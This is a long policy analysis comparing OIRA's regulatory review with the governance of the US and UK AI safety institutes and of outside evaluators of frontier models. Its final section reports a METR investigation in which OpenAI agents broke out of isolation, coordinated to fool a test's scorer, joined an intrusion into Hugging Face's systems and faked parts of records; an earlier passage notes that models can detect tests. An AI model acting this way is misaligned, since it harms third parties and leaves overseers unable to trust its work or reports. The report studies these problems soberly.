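Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA from September 2009 to August 2012, thinks outsiders greatly exaggerate the importance of meetings. In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), he presents the office mainly as a place that collects the rest of the government's views. Its staff of about 45 circulate each draft rule to other departments and White House offices. An EPA rule might go to the departments of Energy, Transportation, Agriculture and Justice, among others. If the staff can't settle a disagreement, it moves up to more senior officials and, very rarely, to the president. Obama himself decided in 2011 to send back the EPA's new limit on ozone.

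Sunstein says that when a rule changes during review, it is usually because of comments from other agencies or the public. He thinks most meetings add nothing to those comments, because some visitors repeat arguments officials already know and others offer only enthusiasm or hostility. In The Regulatory Review, he recalled a series of meetings on one very controversial rule at which industry said only that the rule was bad and OIRA should return it. The meetings had no effect. He argues that even if OIRA held 200 meetings with industry and none with anyone else, and the rule then changed exactly as industry wanted, the meetings might have had no effect on it.

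That last point is logically right, and GAO applied the same caution to its seven cases. It is also hard to refute, because no match between request and change could count against it. Haeder and Yackee found a statistical link between lobbying and change, which they summarize in The Regulatory Review. That link is some evidence on the other side, though controversy could explain it.

Sunstein takes the danger of "epistemic capture" seriously, at least in principle. He means that officials who hear mostly from one side may come to share its view, even if they are trying to be neutral. He doubts that this happens at OIRA, because meetings supply so little of what officials know. He couldn't recall a single meeting that produced entirely new information, but he adds in a footnote that staff ran the vast majority of meetings and that his memory shouldn't be taken as decisive.

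Requiring new information is also too strict a test of whether a meeting influenced a rule. The manganese argument wasn't new, and it still fared better at OIRA than it had at the EPA. Sunstein says that a good meeting can draw attention to one problem and offer a specific fix, which describes the asthma request well. If officials would otherwise have overlooked that problem among thousands of comments, the meeting influenced the rule. So on his account, meetings can still affect particular provisions, even if most are a waste of time.

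John Morrall, OIRA's deputy administrator for almost 30 years until 2008, contradicts Sunstein's claim that the office's main concerns are not political. He told ProPublica that political and economic factors consistently play a role in high-stakes rules. If OIRA approved every rule that the science supported, he said, the result could be "too much political opposition". Morrall's account fits the theory that lobbyists signal trouble ahead, which Sunstein's account contradicts. Both men may be describing what they saw, since Morrall left before Sunstein arrived.

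### Heinzerling's view from the EPA

Heinzerling was the EPA's senior climate-policy counsel in 2009 and then headed its policy office until 2010, so she spent about a year at an agency whose rules Sunstein's OIRA reviewed. She published an account of her experience, *Inside EPA*, in 2014. In the abstract, she writes that environmental rules are "especially hard hit" in how many of them OIRA reviews, how closely it examines them and how much they change. The abstract is reproduced in *Keeping a Close Eye on the Tsar*, a post on the law blog Administrative Law Matters. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, quotes her as saying that OIRA plays a "central and often decisive role" in which rules go forward. She thought the deadlines for review had come to serve only as benchmarks.

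Heinzerling's most telling evidence is an incident she described to ProPublica. The EPA and OIRA could not agree on a rule and were taking the dispute to more senior officials. She drafted a public notice of the disagreement because she understood Clinton's order to require one. OIRA told her "in no uncertain terms" not to release it. One incident doesn't establish a general practice, but no public file would record this kind of incident.

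Some of what she says can be checked against GAO's sample, in which OIRA significantly affected 15 of the EPA's 33 rules (45%) but only 10 of the other agencies' 52 (19%). The sample predates her time at the EPA by several years and comes from a Republican administration, so the pattern doesn't depend on her experience under Obama. OIRA's staff gave GAO much the same explanation as Stuart Shapiro, that the EPA writes more of the expensive rules. The evidence for this was weak. OIRA significantly affected 36% of the economically significant rules, of which there were only 14, and 28% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

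### Where they disagree

Sunstein and Heinzerling disagree on two questions of fact, one of which is why rules are delayed. Sunstein says that delay usually means other agencies have unresolved technical or legal concerns, while the EPA employees in the Administrative Conference's study described orders to wait for the election. Both explanations could be true of different rules. The White House gave its instructions verbally, so there may be no documents showing how many rules each explanation covers.

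The other question is whether OIRA mostly passes on other people's objections or makes its own. An EPA rule on formaldehyde in wood products shows why this is hard to settle. The EPA sent the rule to OIRA in May 2012 and estimated its benefits at $91 million to $278 million, mostly because fewer children would need treatment for asthma. Industry representatives met with OIRA five times. The version that came out of review no longer gave asthma a dollar value, which cut the estimated benefits by more than 80%. The only explanation in the text was that the EPA had "later concluded" that it lacked enough information. ProPublica could not find out who had challenged the estimate. It might have been OIRA's economists, another department or the EPA's own scientists, and industry might have prompted any of them.

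Neither memoir can fill this gap. Sunstein missed most of the meetings, and Heinzerling wasn't present when OIRA's staff discussed them afterward. Each also had a record to defend. Interviews with many officials are a better guide to what is typical. For *Inside the Administrative State* (2006), Bressman and Vandenbergh interviewed the EPA's top political officials from the George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations, but all of them worked at the agency under review. Interviews with OIRA's desk officers, the career staff who review the drafts, would be a better way to check Sunstein's claims about meetings.

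Other parts of the dispute are about standards, and better records wouldn't resolve them. Sunstein could agree that OIRA changes the EPA's rules more than most, but argue that more departments have something useful to add because those rules affect energy, farming and transportation. Heinzerling's objection is partly about who has the right to decide. In *Who Will Run the EPA*, she points out that most environmental statutes give the decision to the EPA's administrator, and few give it to the president or White House aides. On that view, OIRA can overstep its authority even when it improves a rule.

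They also judge openness differently, and Cattaneo's 2022 survey supports Sunstein. It finds that OIRA discloses more about off-the-record contacts than administrative law requires, and more than almost any other agency does. Cattaneo writes that if OIRA is a black box, the agencies are "even-blacker boxes". Heinzerling compares OIRA with the promises in Clinton's order and finds that it breaks them. Both findings can be true, because OIRA could be more open than the EPA about its visitors and still hide its disputes with the EPA.

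The cases here also fit Cattaneo's conclusion that there is little evidence of improper influence. None contains evidence of a promised job or a threat, and OIRA added the missing manganese meeting to its log. But this doesn't answer Heinzerling's main complaint that the White House takes decisions away from the EPA, which it could do without meeting any lobbyists.

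## Who controls the US and UK institutes: the documentary record

Clinton's order sets out who may meet OIRA officials about a rule, how long the review may last and who settles disputes. The American and British AI safety institutes have no comparable public rulebook. Public information about who controls them comes mostly from press releases, one presidential order, a senator's letter and news stories that rely on unnamed officials, and some basic terms appear in none of these sources.

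### What the agreements disclose

In August 2024 the American institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that stopped sharing its models would probably have faced no legal penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

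An institute may also get access to a product before release but look for weaknesses only afterward. In July 2025 the center got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI says that this access helped the center's team understand how the system was built, and that the team attacked it to find weaknesses after the product was released.

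In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do if it didn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

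The same announcement shows that political leaders could change the terms. NIST had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later in May the department deleted a web page about the agreement with the three new companies and did not explain why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

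The British institute also depends on developers' consent. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science was too young for the institute to certify a model as safe. The institute wanted to check companies' safety claims independently and also to be a "constructive partner" to those companies. It can do both only as long as the companies welcome its findings.

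Neither institute's announcements cover who reads a report before it is published, or whether the developer can hold it back. A developer has good reasons to see a draft, since it may notice a faulty test setup or a trade secret. But if it can also veto passages or delay the report until after a launch, the public will read a gentler report than the testers wrote.

| Question | American center | UK AISI |
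|---|---|---|
| Who grants access to unreleased models? | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, voluntarily |
| How long do testers get? | Not stated in its own agreements; up to 30 days under a separate 2026 order | Not stated |
| Who reads a report before publication? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can the developer stop a report? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can political leaders stop a report? | Yes, and they did in June 2026 | Not stated |
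| Who pays? | The US government | The British government |

Publishing everything would not fully solve the problem of checking these tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works well for simple systems, such as the statistical tools some American courts use in sentencing, but less well for the most advanced models, because they can detect a test and change their behavior. That is a reason to add other checks, but the reports should still be published, because outsiders who can't read them can't tell whether the testers considered this possibility.

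### Money and senior staff

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither depends on developers for its budget. The American center receives $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies about $80 million for the British one. Bloomberg, as cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A small budget can still make a tester dependent on developers, because with fewer staff it has to rely more on what they tell it about their models.

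Expertise is the harder thing to get without ties to industry. The Commerce Department's 2024 press release *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named five new leaders. Two came from universities, one from the White House and one from elsewhere in the department. The fifth, Paul Christiano, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded a nonprofit research organization. He was the only one of the five who had worked for an AI developer, but he was in charge of designing and running the tests. At the British institute, Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

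The American institute nearly lost much of its staff in early 2025. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the new administration was targeting it in mass firings of probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker job protection. Most of the institute's staff were probationary. Elon Musk, whose cost-cutting team was behind the threat, also owned xAI, which had signed an agreement to work with the institute. He could therefore help abolish an institute that might test his own company. There is no sign that he used this power to influence a test, and the institute survived. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes its survival to resistance in Congress, the staff's technical skills and general support from the technology industry.

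In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, then dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. According to The Next Web, the department pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

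A general rule against directors with ties to the companies the center tests would have excluded Christiano too, and would have counted Burns's time at OpenAI against him as much as his time at Anthropic. The reports mention only Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". It is reasonable to worry about a director who has just left one of the companies the center tests, but if the reports are right, the dispute probably mattered more than the conflict of interest.

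Fall held the job for about three months. When he resigned in July, the department said his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST only weeks before, took on Fall's job as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an order on government review of new AI models after technology companies raised last-minute concerns, according to heise's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before wider release, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed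 on June 2 allows 30 days.

This is the clearest sign of industry influence in the American record, though it concerns the president's order rather than a test result. Trump disliked AI regulation before anyone complained, so he might have shortened the window anyway. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI czar until March, was instrumental in the delay and dropped his opposition once the window was shortened to 30 days. Sacks came from the industry's investors and had just left government, so it is hard to say whether his role was industry lobbying or part of an argument among the president's advisers.

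The AI Security Institute's published estimates suggest that 30 days isn't enough to test the most worrying models. Quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, staff run a second round with more manual work, which takes another one to two weeks. A big jump in ability calls for a third round of several weeks, with experts attacking the model and sometimes a study of how much it helps people with dangerous tasks. If "several" means three, all three rounds take five to seven weeks. A 14-day period covers the first round and perhaps the second.

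The estimates describe a pilot scheme from the institute's early days, and testers may now be faster or run some rounds at the same time. The American order is also narrower because it covers only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model is good at finding security flaws, a longer window also means that banks and hospitals must wait longer to use it to find flaws in their own systems.

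*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as published in the Federal Register, gives the center almost no formal role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency must design the tests and a voluntary framework for access, and consult the Commerce Department through NIST. According to BGR, the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of even this consultation. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, under terms that protect the developer's confidential information. The order explicitly creates no licensing or mandatory approval requirement.

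The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The Congressional Research Service raises the problem that developers can decline to take part. Either problem can arise without improper contact with industry.

### The halt on publication

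A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause. The center could continue testing and share its results inside the government. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

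That worry justifies keeping some results secret, because a report describing a successful attack on a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the center could have removed such details, or delayed only the reports that contained them. A complete halt also covers reports that would merely embarrass a developer or the government.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported giving the NSA a role but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen American developers. Both evaluations he cited were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and he praised the center for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. So the halt also deprived American developers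 of some favorable publicity, which makes it less likely that they asked for the halt. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

Three days after the Journal's story, and before the order's testing process existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards apparently prompted the action. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. At the time, the director of the US institute was holding technical meetings in Washington, and Lutnick was discussing access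 to advanced models at the G7 summit.

The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the center's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, as it may well have, the center's staff reached a finding that was awkward for their own department, which had just restricted the models over security fears. That would be slight evidence of their independence.

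The problem is that the public heard the result from the company and could not read the test. If the center examined ten models and found strong safeguards in three, and developers could quote its findings but it could not publish them, the public would hear about three good results and no bad ones, even though every test was honest. The undisclosed terms also include whether developers may quote the center's findings and whether the center can correct a misleading quotation.

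### The framework and the move toward the White House

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the access framework, and they finished it two days late. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but disclosed nothing about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government also withheld the test metrics and the start date. On August 4 officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

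Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials at that meeting said they would not publish the framework. This worried people in the industry, who thought companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The secrecy could still help the invited companies, which know what the tests require and can prepare, while smaller competitors have to guess. By contrast, OIRA logs its visitors' names, and everyone can eventually read the rule.

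In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials as saying that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, and the informal arrangement makes it hard to tell whether either has, because no published order sets out what the White House may see, change or block.

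### The British institute's dependence on Washington

The British institute has published more about its methods, including by releasing Inspect, the free software it uses to run tests. By the time it wrote *Early lessons*, it had reported results for four large language models, which it identified by color instead of name. Readers could learn about the general state of the technology but could not tell which company's safeguards were weakest. In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint evaluations of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

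The UK institute's remit changed along with its name in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its earlier program included a societal impacts team that studied, among other things, whether models could manipulate people's beliefs. Axios notes that the announcement followed the Paris AI summit, where US Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The timing suggests the British government may have wanted to please Washington. But the institute already gave priority to chemical, biological and cyber risks, so the change was smaller than the new name implies.

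The institute's reliance on American companies became a bigger problem in September 2026. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan. The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

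Anthropic seems to have complied. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff lacked access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two times within a month that Anthropic did not submit a model. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the Americans use all the time before a release, the British, who are second in line, can test a model only once it is public and everyone else can use it too.

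The security argument for the request is plausible. If a new model can find flaws in American government software, the government will want to fix them before more people have the model. It is less clear why this should exclude a close ally's testers, who could find flaws that the Americans missed. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had dropped the request. Neither the White House nor the two developers had commented when the story came out.

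So the British institute, with about eight times the American institute's funding, could lose its most important access because of a request from an American official. More British funding would not have prevented this, because the developers are American companies and the US government had more power over them when the two governments wanted different things.

### Industry capture or political control?

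Industry capture and political control can look alike from outside, since both can leave an institute silent or lenient. Under political control, elected leaders or their appointees, rather than the industry, decide for their own reasons what the institute may test, say or do. This isn't necessarily improper, because voters can remove a president or a government but not a technical expert. It becomes a problem when leaders use their control to change or hide findings about what a model can do.

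| Event | Best classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreements of 2024 and May 2026 | Neither | They make the center dependent, but no known result changed |
| Threatened firings, early 2025 | Political control | The new administration wanted a smaller government and less emphasis on safety |
| British change of remit, February 2025 | Political control | Ministers set the new priorities |
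| Replacement of Burns, April 2026 | Political control | The reported objection was to a company the administration was fighting |
| Review window cut to 30 days, June 2026 | Developer influence, probably | Industry asked for a shorter window and got most of what it wanted |
| Halt on publication, June 2026 | Political control | White House officials ordered it, citing security |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Political control | The government acted against a developer, perhaps after a tip from another company |
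| Anthropic's quotation of the center | Neither | The company used a finding, with no sign that it had changed it |
| Unpublished framework, August 2026 | Political control | Officials chose secrecy and some in the industry objected |
| US request about UK AISI, September 2026 | Political control | A foreign government asked developers to withhold models |
| Informal reporting to the White House | Political control | The White House asked for it |

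Events are most informative when political leaders and developers seem to have wanted different things. When both wanted a short review window, we can't easily tell who got their way. But Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models, which it presumably did not want to do. Later in June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model*. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). These restrictions would be unlikely if the industry controlled its overseers.

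OpenAI's behavior also does not fit well with the idea that developers wanted a weak center. It called for a stronger center the week before news of the halt broke and asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center still lost its ability to speak publicly. Industry support had also helped save the office from cuts in 2025.

OpenAI's request is evidence against the claim that developers tried to deprive the center of funding, but not against every kind of capture. A company can want a tester to be well funded because it finds that tester agreeable, and a favorable result is worth more from a respected center than from an obscure one.

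Developers also compete with each other, so a government action that hurts one developer doesn't rule out influence by another. If Amazon's concerns did lead to the export controls on Anthropic, one company influenced a government decision at another's expense. Amazon might still have been right about the safeguards, and the government might have found the loophole itself.

The record doesn't prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The shorter review window comes closest, because it moved policy toward what the industry wanted and had lobbied for. Proving capture would still require showing that 90 days was better for the public than 30, given the harm from delay, and the window is only one decision rather than a pattern. The evidence for political control is much stronger. Within about seven months, officials replaced a director, rewrote agreements, stopped publication and redirected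 the center's staff.

Political control could still make the center more vulnerable to industry. A developer that wanted a gentler report once had to persuade technical staff, who could check its arguments against their own tests. If the White House can decide what happens to a report, the developer can lobby the White House instead, where donations and political support count for more. The Brennan Center notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Political control could also hurt a developer that the president dislikes, because officials could release its bad results and keep its rivals' results secret.

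The halt on publication makes either kind of abuse hard to detect. Congress could look for it by obtaining the center's internal reports and comparing them with officials' and developers' public statements about the same models. If the omitted findings mostly reflected badly on companies on good terms with the White House, that would be evidence of favoritism. If officials withheld good and bad results alike, and mainly those with details an attacker could use, the security explanation would be much more plausible.

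## Outside evaluators who depend on developers for access or pay

The White House could stop the American institute from publishing because the institute is part of the government. Private evaluators don't answer to the president, but they depend on developers at least as much as the institutes do. An outside evaluator is a private or nonprofit organization that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. It can get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and some evaluators also take money from the developer.

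### Invited, commissioned or embedded

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluations that a developer opts into from those it commissions and pays for. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding another arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

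| | Invited and unpaid | Commissioned and paid | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Assessors who accept OpenAI's fee | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Who sets the scope? | Both sides agreed on the questions, and OpenAI set the dates | The developer picks the subject and the evaluator picks the methods | Not settled |
| How long does it last? | Six days, over three visits | Usually days, before a release | Permanent, by Anthropic's pledge |
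| What can the evaluator see? | Records that the developer hands over | Mostly the model's answers, sometimes its reasoning | Training, decisions and staff as well as models |
| Who controls publication? | The evaluator publishes after the developer removes non-public information | The developer must approve in writing | No common rule |

A developer can control what an evaluator publishes even if the evaluator refuses payment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as fees or free use of its models, and that some decline. Payment never depends on the result. But assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

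OpenAI describes its review of assessors' publications as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contract excerpts it released require its written approval before any publication and don't limit its grounds for refusing. The assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement are confidential, as are a model's outputs until OpenAI releases that version publicly. A finding serious enough to stop a release would therefore remain confidential, while a similar finding about a released model might not.

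In practice, OpenAI has approved a good deal of outside evaluators' work for publication. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, three organizations that test advanced models, have all published reports on its models after OpenAI reviewed them. Outside assessors also criticized OpenAI's methods for estimating the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others, so readers could judge the refusals for themselves.

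### A week with the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. Evaluators often get only "black-box" access, which lets them ask the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or retrain it on their own data. "White-box" access covers everything that happens inside the model.

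If a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 conversations, an evaluator with time for 500 conversations has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing it happen at least once. With time for 2,000, the chance is 86%. An evaluator that can see the model's output probabilities may not have to wait for a dangerous answer, because it can estimate directly how likely one was.

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of that time. They think evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. Even 20 business days, or four weeks, is shorter than the five to seven weeks that UK AISI's early estimates imply for the most worrying models.

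Kalkar and colleagues cite Stosz and colleagues (2025) on the same problem of "razor-thin" deadlines. Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. A shared standard should save time on negotiation, but Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't specify which kind of access a particular test needs, so a developer and an evaluator can still disagree about what is enough.

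Evaluators also have trouble checking what a company tells them. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance was of some use, but METR could not see how OpenAI had run its tests or how close they had come to a worrying result.

Developers have honest reasons to limit access. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it outputs, and a version without safeguards could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Long evaluations take up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where auditors read documents on site. A short deadline doesn't show that a developer has something to hide, because a company racing a competitor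 may allow only a week even if it expects good results. But a rushed test can still miss dangerous abilities.

### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Within a week, the companies had received a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes the letter as a list of conditions for embedding evaluators.

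On September 18, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

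Anthropic pays Accenture for independent evaluation, although it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, 20 times the American institute's budget and about two and a half times the British one's. If the money goes mainly to salaries, many of the people who know how to test advanced models may end up working for a firm that a developer pays.

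Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, while a small nonprofit that relied on one developer for its income might not be. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and its clients are more likely to adopt models they think are safe. It would therefore have a reason to prefer reassuring findings even if Anthropic paid it nothing.

METR started work at Anthropic under a similar arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is also evaluating Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Any embedded evaluator will have difficulty avoiding operational dependence, because it can't do its job if the company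 revokes its building passes and passwords.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI will treat this first phase as a step toward Altman's stronger promise. No law required OpenAI to keep that promise, so the company could decide for itself what counted as keeping it.

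Kalkar and colleagues see "seeds" of industry capture in the idea of evaluators working inside the companies, and report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. Several of these authors work for evaluation organizations that may compete with Accenture for such work, so they are not neutral either. But they are right that developers still decide which evaluators get access and on what terms. A specific case makes it easier to judge whether an evaluator can publish unfavorable findings on those terms.

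### What METR could see and print

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, reported findings unfavorable to OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to fool the test's automated scorer. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had faked parts of the record, though only in small trials.

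Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the work at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

- *Dates.* OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. Nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later.
- *Questions.* The two sides agreed on seven. OpenAI asked for one of them, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior.
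- *Exclusions.* METR could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good.
- *Data.* METR saw about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself or put questions to the main model involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use that model either.
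- *Publication.* METR could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one, so METR paraphrased others.

METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. For example, the report notes that some context is missing about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

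The report is good evidence that an invited evaluator can publish embarrassing facts about a developer's models, but weaker evidence that one can do so about the developer itself, because the excluded topics were the ones on which OpenAI's management could have looked worst. OpenAI had also admitted the break-in before METR arrived, so keeping METR out would not have kept the incident secret. The question OpenAI added was reasonable, but its answer might partly excuse the company, and METR did find that impossible tasks in the test had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

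METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. Its investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

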